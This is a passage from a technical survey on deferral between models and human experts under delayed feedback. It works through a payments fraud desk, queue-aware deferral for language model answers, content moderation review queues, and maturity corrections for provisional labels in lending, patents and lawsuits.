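Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, solved this by using one option for a long stretch, so that most of the feedback arriving in that stretch belongs to it. The stretches have to be long compared with the delay. Suppose the desk switches between the model and the analyst every 180 days, with random delays that average 60 days. During her stretch, the analyst decides 18,000 cases and makes about 1,080 errors. About 600 of the model's earlier errors are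 also reported in that time, while 360 of hers are not yet reported. The total reported is 1,320, so her error rate appears to be 7.3 percent. The reverse happens in the model's stretch, and its rate appears to be 8.7 percent. The apparent gap is 1.3 points, while the true gap is 4.

The algorithm allows for this leakage when it sets the length of each stretch, and it drops an option only when the difference is too large to be explained by leakage and chance. It lengthens the stretches as the remaining options become harder to tell apart. Some versions also discard the totals from a buffer period between phases. Unlike the queueing method, the algorithm needs the average delay, or an upper limit on it, as an input.

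In return, the regret has nearly the same form as when every outcome carries a label. Pike-Burke and colleagues tested this over 250,000 rounds with two options that succeeded 50 and 60 percent of the time. Learning from totals led to more regret than the queueing method, but the ratio between the two settled at a constant. The long stretches of using one option are still awkward for a real desk, since they mean months of using the worse option for every payment.

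### Deferral rules that look at the case

A deferral rule decides based on the case, so it needs more than one overall comparison. If there are only a few kinds of case, the system can run a separate comparison for each, as Joulani and colleagues suggest. Suppose the desk has ten kinds of payment, with ten cases of each a day. The wait is still 60 days, and choosing the model first for every kind still leads to 240 extra errors if the gap is 4 points for each. But once outcomes start to arrive, collecting 370 for each option takes about 74 days within each kind, instead of 7 for a single overall comparison.

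A statistical model can pool evidence across kinds of case. *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay* (Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour, 2026) studies options described by n features, where the expected loss is a weighted sum of the features, so an outcome for one option is also evidence about the others. It proves that the delay adds a term equal to the longest average delay of any option, and that this term does not depend on the number of features. The best earlier bound multiplied the delay by n^(3/2), or about 89 for 20 features. The result applies to a fixed list of options, and the paper leaves to future work problems in which each round brings a new case.

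Work on classification is closer to deferral because each round brings a new case. *Delaytron* (Manwani and Agarwal, 2022) trains a linear classifier using only delayed feedback on whether each answer was right. The algorithm usually gives the answer with the highest score and sometimes a random one. It stores the case and the probability of the answer it gave, and uses both to adjust its weights when the feedback arrives. Feedback due after the end of the run counts as missing, so a one-year run at the desk would lose the outcomes of its last 6,000 cases, or 16 percent of the total. When the delays are not known in advance, the algorithm's regret grows as √(T + D), where D is again the sum of all delays.

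*Bandit and Delayed Feedback in Online Structured Prediction* (Shibukawa, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) covers more complex answers, such as rankings or sets of labels. With a fixed delay of d rounds and K possible answers, it gives bounds of order √(dKT) and d^(1/3)T^(2/3). The second does not depend directly on K, which helps when the answers are rankings and K is enormous. For a desk with two possible answers, both bounds come to between 20,000 and 21,000. These algorithms learn classifiers, so a deferral system would have to add "ask the analyst" as another possible answer.

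A deferral system could also choose from a prepared list of N candidate rules. For this setting, *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, 2025) proves a bound of order √(KT ln N) + √(D ln N), even if an adversary chooses the delays. With 1,000 rules, the delay term alone would be about 39,000 for the desk's year, more than the number of cases.

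Like the worst-case bound for two options, these guarantees provide no information about the desk's first year. The delay multiplies the regret in them because they allow for arbitrary sequences of cases. According to Lancewicki and colleagues, Dudik and colleagues (2011) proved that when cases and outcomes are random, a fixed delay only adds to the regret, even for rules that take the case into account.

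### Assumptions that deferral breaks

The estimate of 240 errors assumes that the analyst who decided the day-1 payments is just as accurate on day 61. If her accuracy changes, which a later section covers, the outcomes reflect her accuracy two months ago, and a wrong choice may lead to extra errors more than once.

The algorithms also treat each outcome as final. In the queueing method, the base algorithm uses each outcome only once, so if it counts a payment as good and the customer disputes it a month later, the algorithm can't revise that outcome.

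Another assumption is that the delay does not depend on whether the decision was right. Fraud labels violate this, because wrongly declined payments never produce an outcome. The results for lost outcomes do not help, because the outcomes that do arrive are not a fair sample. Lancewicki and colleagues simulated an extreme case with three options and 60,000 rounds. Successes of the best option and failures of the others arrived 5,000 rounds late, so at first the learner saw only the best option's failures and the others' successes. Ordinary elimination discarded the best option and never recovered. UCB favoured the wrong options at first and did not make up the loss.

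Their remedy calculates two estimates for each option, one that counts all its pending cases as right and one that counts them all as wrong. The system drops an option only if its optimistic estimate is below another option's pessimistic one. This is safe but slow when the queue is long. If the desk alternates between its two options, each has about 3,000 pending cases. The system can detect a 4-point gap only when pending cases are less than 4 percent of all the cases each option has handled, which takes more than four years.

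For linear bandits, Schlisselberg and colleagues fix the sample in advance and wait until nearly all of its outcomes have arrived. The desk could do the same by comparing only payments from its first two weeks and ignoring newer ones until they are equally old. Outcomes that never arrive would still be missing. When options share features, delays that depend on the outcome also increase the loss by a factor of about √n, and Schlisselberg and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this.

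The guarantee for parallel copies holds only if the delay does not depend on which option the system chooses. In a deferral system, the delay often depends on that choice, because an analyst who receives more cases takes longer to reach each one.

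## Delay caused by the reviewers' own queue

In some systems the only label is the expert's own review. For instance, the payments desk could avoid the 60-day wait by treating the analyst's verdict on a payment as the truth. The label delay would then be the time a payment spends in her queue, which depends on the deferral rule. If she can review 50 payments a day and the rule sends her 60, the queue grows by 10 a day. After 30 days it contains 300 payments, and the next one waits six days for its label. Each deferral therefore produces a label but can also delay later ones. Algorithms designed for delays that don't depend on the system's choices don't account for this effect.

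### When to defer to a busy expert

Saketos and colleagues analysed this trade-off in October 2026 for a language model whose answers an expert can check. At most one query arrives per round. The model answers it and reports a confidence level, such as the share of 20 generated answers that agree. The system then either returns the answer unchecked or puts the query in the expert's queue.

Let B_t be the number of queries waiting at the start of round t, and C_t the number of reviews the expert can complete before the next round. A_t is 1 if the system defers and 0 if it does not. The queue then changes as follows:

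B_(t+1) = max(0, B_t + A_t − C_t).

The queue has a maximum length, and when it is full the system has to return the model's answer. The cost of a round is

c_hold × B_t + c_exp × A_t + c_e × (1 − A_t)(1 − Y_t),

where Y_t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system pays c_hold for every query in the queue, c_exp for each review it requests, and c_e for each wrong answer it returns.

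If the model's accuracy at confidence level j is h_j, returning its answer costs c_e(1 − h_j) on average. Deferring costs c_exp plus the expected increase in future costs from having one more query in the queue. This sum is the marginal cost of deferral, M_t(b), when b queries are already waiting. The best rule defers if

c_e(1 − h_j) > M_t(b),

or equivalently if h_j is below the threshold 1 − M_t(b)/c_e. Saketos and colleagues proved that M_t(b) never falls as the queue gets longer, so a long queue can only make the rule more reluctant to defer.

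In their main experiments, an error costs 1, a review 0.25 and each round of waiting 0.03, and the expert has a 35 percent chance of completing a review in each round. The marginal cost of deferring a query is easiest to calculate in the last round, because no later query can get stuck behind it. In that round, it is the review cost plus 0.03 for each round the query is expected to wait.

| Queries already waiting | Expected wait | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
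|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 rounds | 0.31 | 69% |
| 3 | 10.4 rounds | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 21.9 rounds | 0.91 | 9% |

A query on which the model is 60 percent accurate would go to an idle expert, but not to one with three queries waiting. The 69 percent in the first row is the highest threshold the best rule uses with these costs.

### Learning the model's accuracy from completed reviews

The system does not know h_j at the start and has to estimate it from reviews. KL-PBD, the algorithm that Saketos and colleagues propose, replaces each unknown accuracy with a lower confidence bound. This is the lowest accuracy q that satisfies

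N × kl(ĥ, q) ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where N is the number of completed reviews at that confidence level, ĥ is the share of them in which the model was right, and T is the total number of rounds. The function kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly an accuracy of q fits the observed share. Queries still in the queue do not count towards N. In each round, the algorithm calculates the best rule as if these lower bounds were the true accuracies, and follows it.

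With no reviews, the bound is zero, so the algorithm starts by deferring at every level as long as the queue is short. Over 100,000 rounds, 20 correct answers in 20 reviews give a bound of only 50 percent. If the threshold is 69 percent, the model needs 39 correct answers in a row at that level before the algorithm starts relying on its answers.

A plain average would need fewer reviews, but it can stay wrong indefinitely. Suppose the model is right on half the queries at some level and the threshold is 69 percent, so the system should defer them. The first reviewed answer has a 50 percent chance of being correct. If it is, the average is 100 percent, and the system starts returning the model's answers at that level. Unless the queries already in the queue bring the average below the threshold, the reviews stop, and the expected loss on each later query is 0.50 instead of 0.31. An average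 that is too low does less damage, because the system keeps deferring and the reviews eventually raise it.

### Regret guarantees

The benchmark for KL-PBD is the best policy that knows every h_j and faces the same queue. Regret therefore measures only the loss from not knowing the model's accuracy, and excludes the waiting that even this policy cannot avoid. With K confidence levels, KL-PBD's regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithmic factors. If every accuracy is at least γ away from each threshold it doesn't exactly equal, the regret is at most of order K ln(T)/γ. Saketos and colleagues also proved lower bounds that show no algorithm can improve much on either rate.

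Late labels contribute only an additive term to the regret, as they did with a fixed delay, because the queue's maximum length limits how many labels can be missing at once.

When an accuracy is very close to the threshold, it is hard to tell which side it is on, but each mistake adds little regret. In a simulation with ten levels, immediate reviews and 200,000 rounds, regret was 250 when the accuracies were 0.25 percentage points from the threshold, 1,596 at 1.9 points and 235 at 15 points.

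### Tests on question answering

Saketos and colleagues tested the algorithm on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Reviews came from the answer key instead of human experts, after a random wait in the queue. Queries were drawn at random from each dataset, so the model's accuracy never changed.

The table gives the average regret over 100,000 queries for the language model Qwen3-4B. One unit is the cost of one wrong answer.

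| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious variant | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Agreement between answers taken as accuracy, no learning | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Learning with a confidence bound, queue ignored unless full | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

On MedMCQA, agreement between the 20 answers predicted accuracy poorly. Even when all 20 agreed, the model was right only 79 percent of the time, and at lower levels of agreement its accuracy barely changed. Learning from reviews was clearly worthwhile there. On NuminaMath, agreement was informative, and relying on it alone beat KL-PBD. The same happened in three of the nine combinations of model and dataset. KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine, but the regret theorems are about KL-PBD, not KL-PBD+.

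The plain average's regret also varied widely between runs. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on NuminaMath, it ranged from 11 to 10,658 across 100 runs. In all nine combinations, the runs that deferred least tended to have the highest regret, as expected from the lock-in argument.

#### The effect of service rate

Taking the queue into account helps more when the expert works slowly. In a further test on MedMCQA with 50,000 queries, KL-PBD had a regret of 113 when the expert completed a review every round, against 158 for the method that ignores the queue. When the chance of completing a review fell to 20 percent per round, KL-PBD had a regret of 66, against 10,060 for the other method. At that rate, methods that ignored the queue kept it full in 41 to 56 percent of rounds.

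Regret can be low even when many answers are wrong, because a slow expert also limits the benchmark. In a separate simulation, the share of correct answers rose from 77 percent at a service rate of 0.2 to 99 percent at a rate of 1. Regret was 194 at the slowest rate and reached its highest value, 301, at a rate of 0.8, where 96 percent of answers were correct.

A higher holding cost also leaves less evidence to learn from. When Saketos and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 0.5 in this simulation, the number of completed reviews in 50,000 rounds fell from about 25,000 to 11,000.

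A better deferral rule cannot always make up for too few reviewers. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026), which studies AI systems whose reliability drifts, shows that under some combinations of arrivals and drift, no policy can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly. A cap like the one in Saketos and colleagues' model prevents this growth, but only by returning more unreviewed answers.

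### Content moderation

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models a social platform that must keep or remove each post as soon as it arrives. The platform also decides whether to add the post to a review queue, and which waiting post the reviewers see next. A wrong decision does harm in every period until a reviewer reverses it. The delay of a label therefore depends on how many posts the platform defers and the order in which reviewers see them.

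Suppose one post arrives per period, people view it for ℓ periods, and reviewers finish one post every two periods on average. If the platform never defers a post to reviewers, each mistake lasts all ℓ periods. If it defers every post, the queue grows until posts wait longer than ℓ periods, and most reviews come too late to matter. Lykouris and Weng proved that both policies have an average regret proportional to ℓ.

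Their own rule, BACID, adds a post of type k to the queue if

β × r_k × ℓ_k ≥ Q_k,

where r_k is the expected loss per period from leaving the post unreviewed, ℓ_k its lifetime and Q_k the number of posts of that type already waiting. The constant β is 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max the longest lifetime. With one type, a lifetime of 400 periods and a loss of 0.5 per period, the platform admits new posts while no more than 10 are waiting. A post that joins behind 10 others waits about 22 periods, a small part of its life. The average regret is of order √(Kℓ_max), even if arrivals and staffing vary over time.

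Unlike the average regret of KL-PBD, this figure does not shrink to zero as the system gains experience. Lykouris and Weng's benchmark assumes that admitted posts are reviewed without delay, so every real policy performs worse than it. The two models' regret figures are therefore not comparable.

#### Learning which posts to remove

BACID needs r_k as an input. The usual way to learn r_k is to assume the highest value that the reviews so far allow, which makes the platform defer more when it is unsure. KL-PBD's low estimate of the model's accuracy has the same effect. In content moderation, however, this approach is not enough, because the platform also has to learn whether to keep or remove posts that nobody reviews.

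Lykouris and Weng illustrate the problem with text posts and videos. The platform already knows that half of the text posts are harmful, but it knows nothing about videos, 95 percent of which are harmful. Videos have a much shorter life, so the platform gains less from reviewing one and sends few of them to review. Reviewers always take a post from the longer queue, which is the text queue, so they almost certainly never see a video. Without labels, the platform's estimate of the harm from videos stays at zero, so the platform keeps them all.

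The remedy, an algorithm called OLBACID, adds a second queue with room for one post. A post enters it if there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether the platform should keep or remove posts of its type, and reviewers look at it before any other post. This takes some reviewing time, but the extra regret per period shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Another version handles many types of post by describing each post with a list of features, so that a review of one type is also evidence about others. It groups types that take about equally long to review and reviews the posts in each group in order of arrival. The missing labels in a group then always belong to its most recently admitted posts, and their number cannot exceed the limit on the group's queue. This lets Lykouris and Weng analyse the delay much as if it were fixed, even though it depends on the platform's decisions.

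### When reviewers make mistakes

Both models treat the review as the truth, so the expert's accuracy is 100 percent by assumption and no review can reveal an expert's mistake. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer, and Lykouris and Weng assume that reviewers observe exactly how harmful a post is.

If the reviewer makes mistakes, her reviews measure how often the model agrees with her, not how often it is right. At the payments desk, the model is right on 90 percent of payments and the analyst on 94 percent. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.90 × 0.94 + 0.10 × 0.06 = 85.2 percent of payments, so the model seems 4.8 points less accurate than it is. If the analyst errs only on payments that the model also gets wrong, they agree on 96 percent, and the model seems 6 points more accurate than it is. Collecting more reviews makes the estimate more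 precise but does not correct this bias.

The desk would also overestimate the benefit of deferral. With these accuracies, deferral is worthwhile only if the review and the wait together cost no more than 0.04 times as much as an error. A desk that knew the model's accuracy but believed the analyst never erred would accept a cost of up to 0.10. If it held the same belief about the analyst but used the 85.2 percent estimate of the model's accuracy, it would accept up to 0.148.

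If the desk knew that she erred on 6 percent of every kind of payment, it could add 0.06 to the cost of a review and correct its estimate of the model. But it needs chargebacks or other outcomes to measure her error rate, so it would still have to wait 60 days.

Her error rate may also depend on how much work the rule sends her. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses mammogram data in which the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings. Its method accounts for the expert's recent workload before deferring another case. In Saketos and colleagues' model, a long queue delays reviews but never makes them less accurate, so their threshold would defer too many cases to a tired expert.

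Busy reviewers may also check fewer cases properly. In the model of *Queue & AI* (2026), reviewers examine an AI draft only if its warning signs exceed a threshold that rises when the queue is congested. If a deferral system recorded every draft they let through as correct, the AI would seem more accurate whenever the reviewers were overloaded.

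## When "no complaint yet" is counted as a correct decision

Few desks want to wait the 120 days or so that card disputes take to finish. They can instead use provisional labels, counting every approved payment as good until a cardholder disputes it. Most of these labels are right, but frauds that nobody has reported yet make recent decisions look better than they are.

The damage is greatest when a deferral rule compares decision-makers whose cases have had different amounts of time for complaints to arrive. Suppose two analysts at the payments desk have each approved 1,000 ambiguous payments. Six percent of Analyst A's approvals were fraudulent, and cardholders have reported 95 percent of those frauds. Analyst B started recently. Nine percent of his approvals were fraudulent, but cardholders have reported only half of those frauds so far.

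| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved frauds | 60 | 90 |
| Reported so far | 57 | 45 |
| Error rate on record | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Maturity | 95% | 50% |
| Recorded rate divided by maturity | 6.0% | 9.0% |

A rule that counts "no complaint yet" as a correct decision would send the next case to B, who misses 50 percent more fraud than A. Dividing by maturity correctly ranks A above B.

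B wrongly ranks above A in the record as long as B's maturity is less than two-thirds of A's, because 6 is two-thirds of 9. If A's maturity is 95 percent, B's has to reach about 63 percent to correct the ranking. At Ant International, 64 percent of chargebacks had arrived by day 30, so B's payments would be about a month old before A ranked first.

In practice, the desk sees the 57 and 45 reports but not the maturities. In *Drift or Immaturity?*, a study of late labels in lending, patents and lawsuits, Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) point out that a young group's record so far is equally consistent with any continuation. If all the payments are still within the time limit for disputes, A's eventual error rate could be anywhere from 5.7 to 100 percent, and B's from 4.5 to 100 percent. The cautious method of Lancewicki and colleagues, which counts pending cases first as right and then as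 wrong, could not tell the two analysts apart. Any correction that gives a narrower range has to assume something about when the missing reports will arrive.

### Waiting for mature labels

The simplest correction is to use only payments at least 120 days old. Their labels are nearly final, but the desk then ignores its latest 12,000 cases and learns nothing about B for his first four months. Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe the same dilemma in predicting online purchases, where a system needs both accurate labels and fresh data.

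A simpler method compares the analysts' payments at the same age. If the desk counts only frauds reported within 30 days of the payment, and includes only payments at least 30 days old, A's rate is 3.8 percent and B's is 5.8 percent. Both rates are too low, but their order is right if cardholders report fraud equally fast for both analysts.

Waiting also assumes that old cases resemble new ones. Yin and colleagues tested this on US mortgages, which may default years after the loan is made. At the end of each year from 2006 to 2018, they trained a model on each loan's status at the time and used it to predict the seven-year default rate of the six most recent annual groups of loans. Training on these provisional labels gave a median error of 66 percent in 2006–2012 and 59 percent in 2013–2018. Training only on mature loans gave larger errors, 78 and 116 percent, because default rates had changed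 tenfold during the housing crisis.

### Modelling the event and its delay together

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) describes a method that uses recent cases without treating their outcomes as final. Advertisers want to know whether someone who saw an advert will buy, but the purchase may come up to a month later. Chapelle added a second model of the delay to help decide whether a missing purchase means "no" or "too early to tell".

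Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the method in detail. For a fraud desk, let p be the chance that an approved payment is fraudulent, and let the delay until the report follow an exponential distribution with rate λ. Both may depend on the features of the payment. A fraud reported after d days then contributes

p × λ × e^(−λd)

to the likelihood, and a payment of age a without a report contributes

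1 − p + p × e^(−λa).

The second expression adds the chance that the payment is good to the chance that it is a fraud nobody has reported yet. For one of B's payments, p is 0.09 and half the reports should have arrived, so the sum is 0.91 + 0.045 = 0.955. If no report has arrived, the chance that the payment is a fraud is 0.045/0.955, or 4.7 percent, but a provisional label would set it to zero.

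The desk has to estimate p and λ together. One method, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess for both and uses it to calculate the chance that each unreported payment is fraudulent. It then re-estimates p and λ, counting each unreported payment as that fraction of a fraud, and repeats the two steps. *Adaptive Experimentation with Delayed Binary Feedback* (2022) uses this method during an online experiment, so the system chooses between options using rates corrected for delayed feedback.

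An exponential curve fits the arrival times of card chargebacks fairly well. If 64.1 percent arrive by day 30, the curve predicts 87 percent by day 60, 95 percent by day 90 and 98 percent by day 120. The shares measured at Ant International were 85, 94 and 99 percent. The curve would be a poor fit for the mix of fast and slow reports in the Pix simulator.

The method assumes that the true rate stays fixed over time, so it does not account for an analyst who improves or tires. It also assumes that a recorded event never reverses, but a merchant can successfully contest a chargeback. Finally, one delay curve may not suit everyone. *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails and can change over time.

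Fitting is also slow, because the likelihood can have several peaks. Safari and colleagues therefore first fit an ordinary model to the provisional labels. They then multiply candidate eventual rates by the share of events that should have arrived by each age, and look for the rates whose products match that model's predictions on average. If the model uses no features, this amounts to dividing the recorded rate by the average of those shares.

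In Yin and colleagues' mortgage test, Chapelle's model reduced the error to 38 percent in 2006–2012 and 23 percent in 2013–2018. A method from Yang and colleagues, which trains on fresh data and reweights it to account for missing events, reduced the error only to 56 and 53 percent in the same periods.

### A separate prediction for each delay period

Another approach avoids assuming a shape for the distribution of delays. *Multi-Head Online Learning for Delayed Feedback Modeling* (Gao, 2022) divides the waiting time into periods, such as day 1, day 2, days 3–7 and days 8–30, and gives each its own output, or head, in one model. The first head can learn from a case after one day, and only the last head has to wait the full 30 days.

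Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, show how to combine the heads. Each head predicts h_b, the chance of an event in period b if none has happened earlier. The chance of an event in any of the B periods is then

1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_B).

If 5 percent of payments are reported in the first month and 2 percent of the rest are reported later, the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9 percent. This formula works only if each head trains only on payments that were not reported in an earlier period. Otherwise the head learns the share of all payments that are reported in its own period, and the product is wrong.

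However, each head has fewer frauds to learn from. On Ant International's timetable, about 38 of A's 60 missed frauds would come to light in the first 30 days, 13 in the next 30, 5 in the third and 3 in the fourth, which is too few for a head to learn much. Tejera Vicente and colleagues compensate by also training the same network to predict something with more data, such as how much a visitor engages with a website. Their method matched an advanced delayed-feedback method on advertising data.

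The method also has a small bias. It adds a case to the data for the case's current period as soon as an event occurs, but adds a case of the same age without an event only when the period ends. The youngest data therefore contain too many events, which matters little if the record is long. For a new analyst, the late heads have no evidence in the first months, so their predictions rest entirely on data from colleagues.

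### Pooling by maturity

If the desk needs only an error rate for each analyst, it can skip the modelling of individual payments. It divides the payments into k groups by age, with n payments in each, and calculates

(S_1 + … + S_k) / (n × (m_1 + … + m_k)),

where S_j is the number of reported frauds in group j and m_j is that group's maturity. Suppose A has approved 1,000 payments in each of four months, and the groups are now 30, 60, 90 and 120 days old. With a true rate of 6 percent, about 38, 51, 57 and 60 frauds will have come to light. Those 206 reports are 5.2 percent of 4,000 payments. The maturities sum to 3.43, so the corrected rate is 206/3,430, or 6.0 percent.

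In effect, the youngest group counts as 640 mature payments instead of 1,000. Insurers use the same calculation, which they call the Cape Cod method, to estimate claims that have not come in yet. It averages over the whole period, so if A's error rate rose last month, three older groups would dilute the evidence.

### Why more data makes adaptive windows worse

The usual remedy for such changes is an adaptive window, whose length is set from the data. Lepski's rule, for example, extends the window into the past as long as the average over the longer window agrees with the averages over shorter ones. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), a drift detector, splits the record in two and drops the older part if the two averages differ by more than chance would explain.

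Both assume final labels. With provisional ones, older months show higher recorded error rates even if nobody's accuracy has changed. In the four-month example, A's recorded error rate is 3.8 percent for the latest month and 5.6 percent for the three older months together. With 1,000 payments a month, the difference is a little over two standard errors, so a detector with a threshold of three would keep all four months. With 10,000 a month, the difference is more than seven standard errors, so the detector would drop the older months. Its estimate would then fall from 5.2 to 3.8 percent, further from the true 6 percent.

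Yin and colleagues proved that this happens in general. Once there are enough data, Lepski's rule and ADWIN detect a real difference between the groups, but one that comes from their age. They then keep only the youngest group, whose labels are the least complete, even though every longer window would have given a smaller error.

Their remedy is to apply Lepski's rule to the maturity-corrected rates. With high probability, the error is then at most

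20 × min over k of [δ × a_k + √(p_max × L / (n × M_k)) + L / (n × M_k)].

k is the number of groups in the window, δ is the largest true change between neighbouring groups, and a_k is the average age gap between the youngest group and the rest, weighted by maturity. M_k is the sum of the maturities, p_max is an upper limit on the true rate, and L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the error from using old data, and the other two are the error from using too little data. In typical cases, no method can improve on this by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

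In 972 simulated settings, the median error of the uncorrected Lepski rule rose from 54 percent with 1,000 cases per group to 80 percent with a million. ADWIN's rose from 52 to 80 percent. Using all the provisional labels without a window gave an error of 30 percent, so both methods did worse than not adapting at all. The corrected rule's error fell from 18 to 1 percent.

The problem was harder on real mortgages, where the corrected rule still had an error of 50 percent with 200,000 loans per annual group, compared with 90 percent for the uncorrected rule. Even the best corrected window chosen in hindsight had an error of 44 percent, so most of the gain came from the correction rather than the choice of window. The constants in the proof are also too conservative for small samples. With 10,000 loans per group, the version that used them had an error of 189 percent, the worst of all the rules.

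#### The error floor

The corrected rule depends on accurate maturity estimates. If the desk assumes that B's payments are 50 percent mature when they are 40 percent mature, his recorded rate will be 3.6 percent, and dividing by 0.5 will give 7.2 percent instead of 9. Even a million more payments would not correct this error, because they would only make the estimate of 7.2 percent more precise.

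Yin and colleagues proved that a relative error η in the youngest group's maturity leaves an error of order p_max × η, however much data there is. They also simulated young groups whose events arrived faster than those in older groups. When they corrected all groups with one timing curve, the median error rose from 29 percent with 10,000 cases per group to 50 percent with a million.

### When the reporting speed is unknown

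Desks usually estimate maturity from older cases, assuming that new reports will arrive at the same speed. Insurers call one version of this the chain ladder. If the count of reports in old groups grew by half between day 30 and day 120, the method assumes the new group's count will too. When events arrive faster in the new group than they did in the old ones, the chain ladder overestimates the new group's rate. In an example from Yin and colleagues, events arrive 30 percent faster and the analyst sees two years of a seven-year period. The method then overstates the rate by 19 percent, so a true fall of up to 16 percent looks like a rise.

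In principle, we can estimate a group's speed from its own data. A higher rate multiplies the whole curve of reports, while a higher speed compresses it along the time axis, and these changes produce different shapes unless the curve is a pure power of time. But early on the shapes are very similar. In the two-year example, where maturity is 24 percent, not knowing the speed makes the standard error 7.6 times larger, so it would take 58 times as much data to match the precision we would have if we knew the speed.

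The factor of 58 is specific to that example. At four years it drops to 3.8, and if events follow a log-normal curve, which starts much more slowly, it is about 7 at a maturity of 21 percent. If the two analysts' reports follow an exponential curve, the same theory implies that when the speed is unknown, A needs about 5 percent more data at 95 percent maturity and B needs about 13 times as much at 50 percent. With 45 reported frauds, the standard error of B's rate would be roughly 15 percent of the rate if the desk knew the speed and more than 50 percent if it did not. The larger error is too large to distinguish a rate of 9 percent from one of 6 percent. These formulas assume large samples, so they are only a rough guide with so few frauds.

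### Mortgages, patents, business loans and lawsuits

Yin and colleagues tested the corrections on 4.2 million mortgages (default within seven years), 1.9 million US patent applications (grant within six years), 1.4 million small-business loans (write-off within six years) and 3.9 million federal civil cases (settlement within three years). For each past date, they estimated the youngest groups' eventual event rates from the data available then and compared the estimates with later outcomes. The table gives the median errors.

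| Method | Mortgages, 2006–12 | Mortgages, 2013–18 | Patents | Business loans | Civil cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional labels | 68% | 55% | 51% | 61% | 31.5% |
| Chain ladder | 59% | 35% | 26% | 34% | 3.6% |
| Chain ladder with exact ages and outside conditions | 60% | 24% | 13% | 29% | 2.9% |
| The same, with a separate speed for each group | 54% | 26% | 7% | 29% | 3.3% |
| Hazard model | 51% | 17% | 3.4% | 19% | 2.0% |

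The outside conditions include house prices and unemployment. For each month of a case's age, the hazard model estimates the chance that a case still open has the event or leaves for another reason, such as early repayment. The model uses the same timing curve for all groups.

Every correction beat provisional labels, but during the housing crisis even the best one was off by half. Estimating a separate speed for each group brought no significant gain in any of the four data sets, though only the business loan data were enough to rule out a gain of 15 percent. Using separate speeds is also risky. In the patent data, they raised the error for 2012, near the turning point, from 5 to 21 percent, but cut the error for 2015 from 14 to 3 percent, after examiners had been working faster for several years.

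Two results for the hazard model need a caveat. Its patent estimates used the backlog of pending applications, which the outcomes influence. When the backlog excluded the applications under study, the hazard model's error was 7.5 percent, compared with 17 percent for the method with separate speeds. In the business loan data, many repayment dates before mid-2005 were placeholders. A model fitted only to later months was about 15 percent less accurate than the method with separate speeds.

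The results on business loans and civil cases are the strongest evidence, because Yin and colleagues published their plan before downloading the data. Training classifiers on maturity-corrected labels instead of provisional ones reduced the error in their predicted group rates by 73 percent on loans and 91 percent on civil cases. This is a weak test, since it compares the correction only with no correction, but it confirms that most of the error comes from missing events rather than finer details of timing.

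Correction also reduced false alarms. On business loans, ADWIN falsely signalled a fall in the rate 100 times with provisional labels and 3 times with chain-ladder labels, but with chain-ladder labels it missed 8 real falls. On civil cases, correction cut false alarms from 11 to none, and ADWIN missed no real falls. The trade-off was less favourable on mortgages, where chain-ladder labels cut false alarms from 15 to 3 but ADWIN missed 6 real changes.

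### When one expert's mistakes come to light sooner

None of these tests involved human experts or a deferral rule, so any conclusions about deferral are inferences, although much of the reasoning is simple arithmetic.

The closest theory is a bandit problem in which delays differ between options. In *Stochastic bandits with arm-dependent delays*, Manegueu, Vernade and colleagues (2020) study purchases, where a purchase that hasn't arrived yet counts as a failure, so the slower option looks worse than it is. Their algorithm, PatientBandits, adds a margin to each option's score for purchases that may still arrive. The margin is at least 2/√N after N cases, which is 6.3 percentage points after 1,000, and it shrinks more slowly if very long delays are common. The algorithm must be given an upper limit on how common such delays are.

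In fraud review, the bias runs the other way. An expert whose errors are reported slowly looks better than he is, so the desk overuses him instead of abandoning him. Each new payment it sends him is at first recorded as a success. Suppose the desk switches entirely to B, while A's old record settles at an error rate of 6 percent. If the desk keeps all of B's payments on record, and reports follow the exponential curve for chargebacks, B's recorded rate passes 6 percent after about 83 days. If the desk keeps only his last 60 days to stay up to date, on average no more than 57 percent of the eventual chargebacks on those payments have been reported. His recorded rate then levels off at 5.2 percent, below A's, so the desk never switches back.

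Dividing by maturity corrects for unreported errors when two decision-makers' cases differ only in age, but it may not when one's errors take longer to surface. Suppose the analyst approves fraud in 6 percent of her cases and the model in 10 percent of its cases, and all the payments are 60 days old. The model handles small purchases that cardholders rarely check, so only 50 percent of its frauds have been reported, compared with 85 percent of the analyst's. The recorded fraud rates are therefore 5.0 percent for the model and 5.1 percent for the analyst. A shared timing curve divides both rates by the same number, so the model still appears to approve less fraud.

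Yin and colleagues proved the corresponding result for types of case within a group. A type whose events take longer to appear looks less likely to have the event than it is, and more data do not correct this. On mortgages, their correction brought the predicted rates of whole annual groups closer to the truth but barely changed the ranking of loans within a group. They also tried giving each loan its own maturity, based on features such as the credit score, but this failed the test they had set in advance because the effect of credit score on timing varied too much from year to year.

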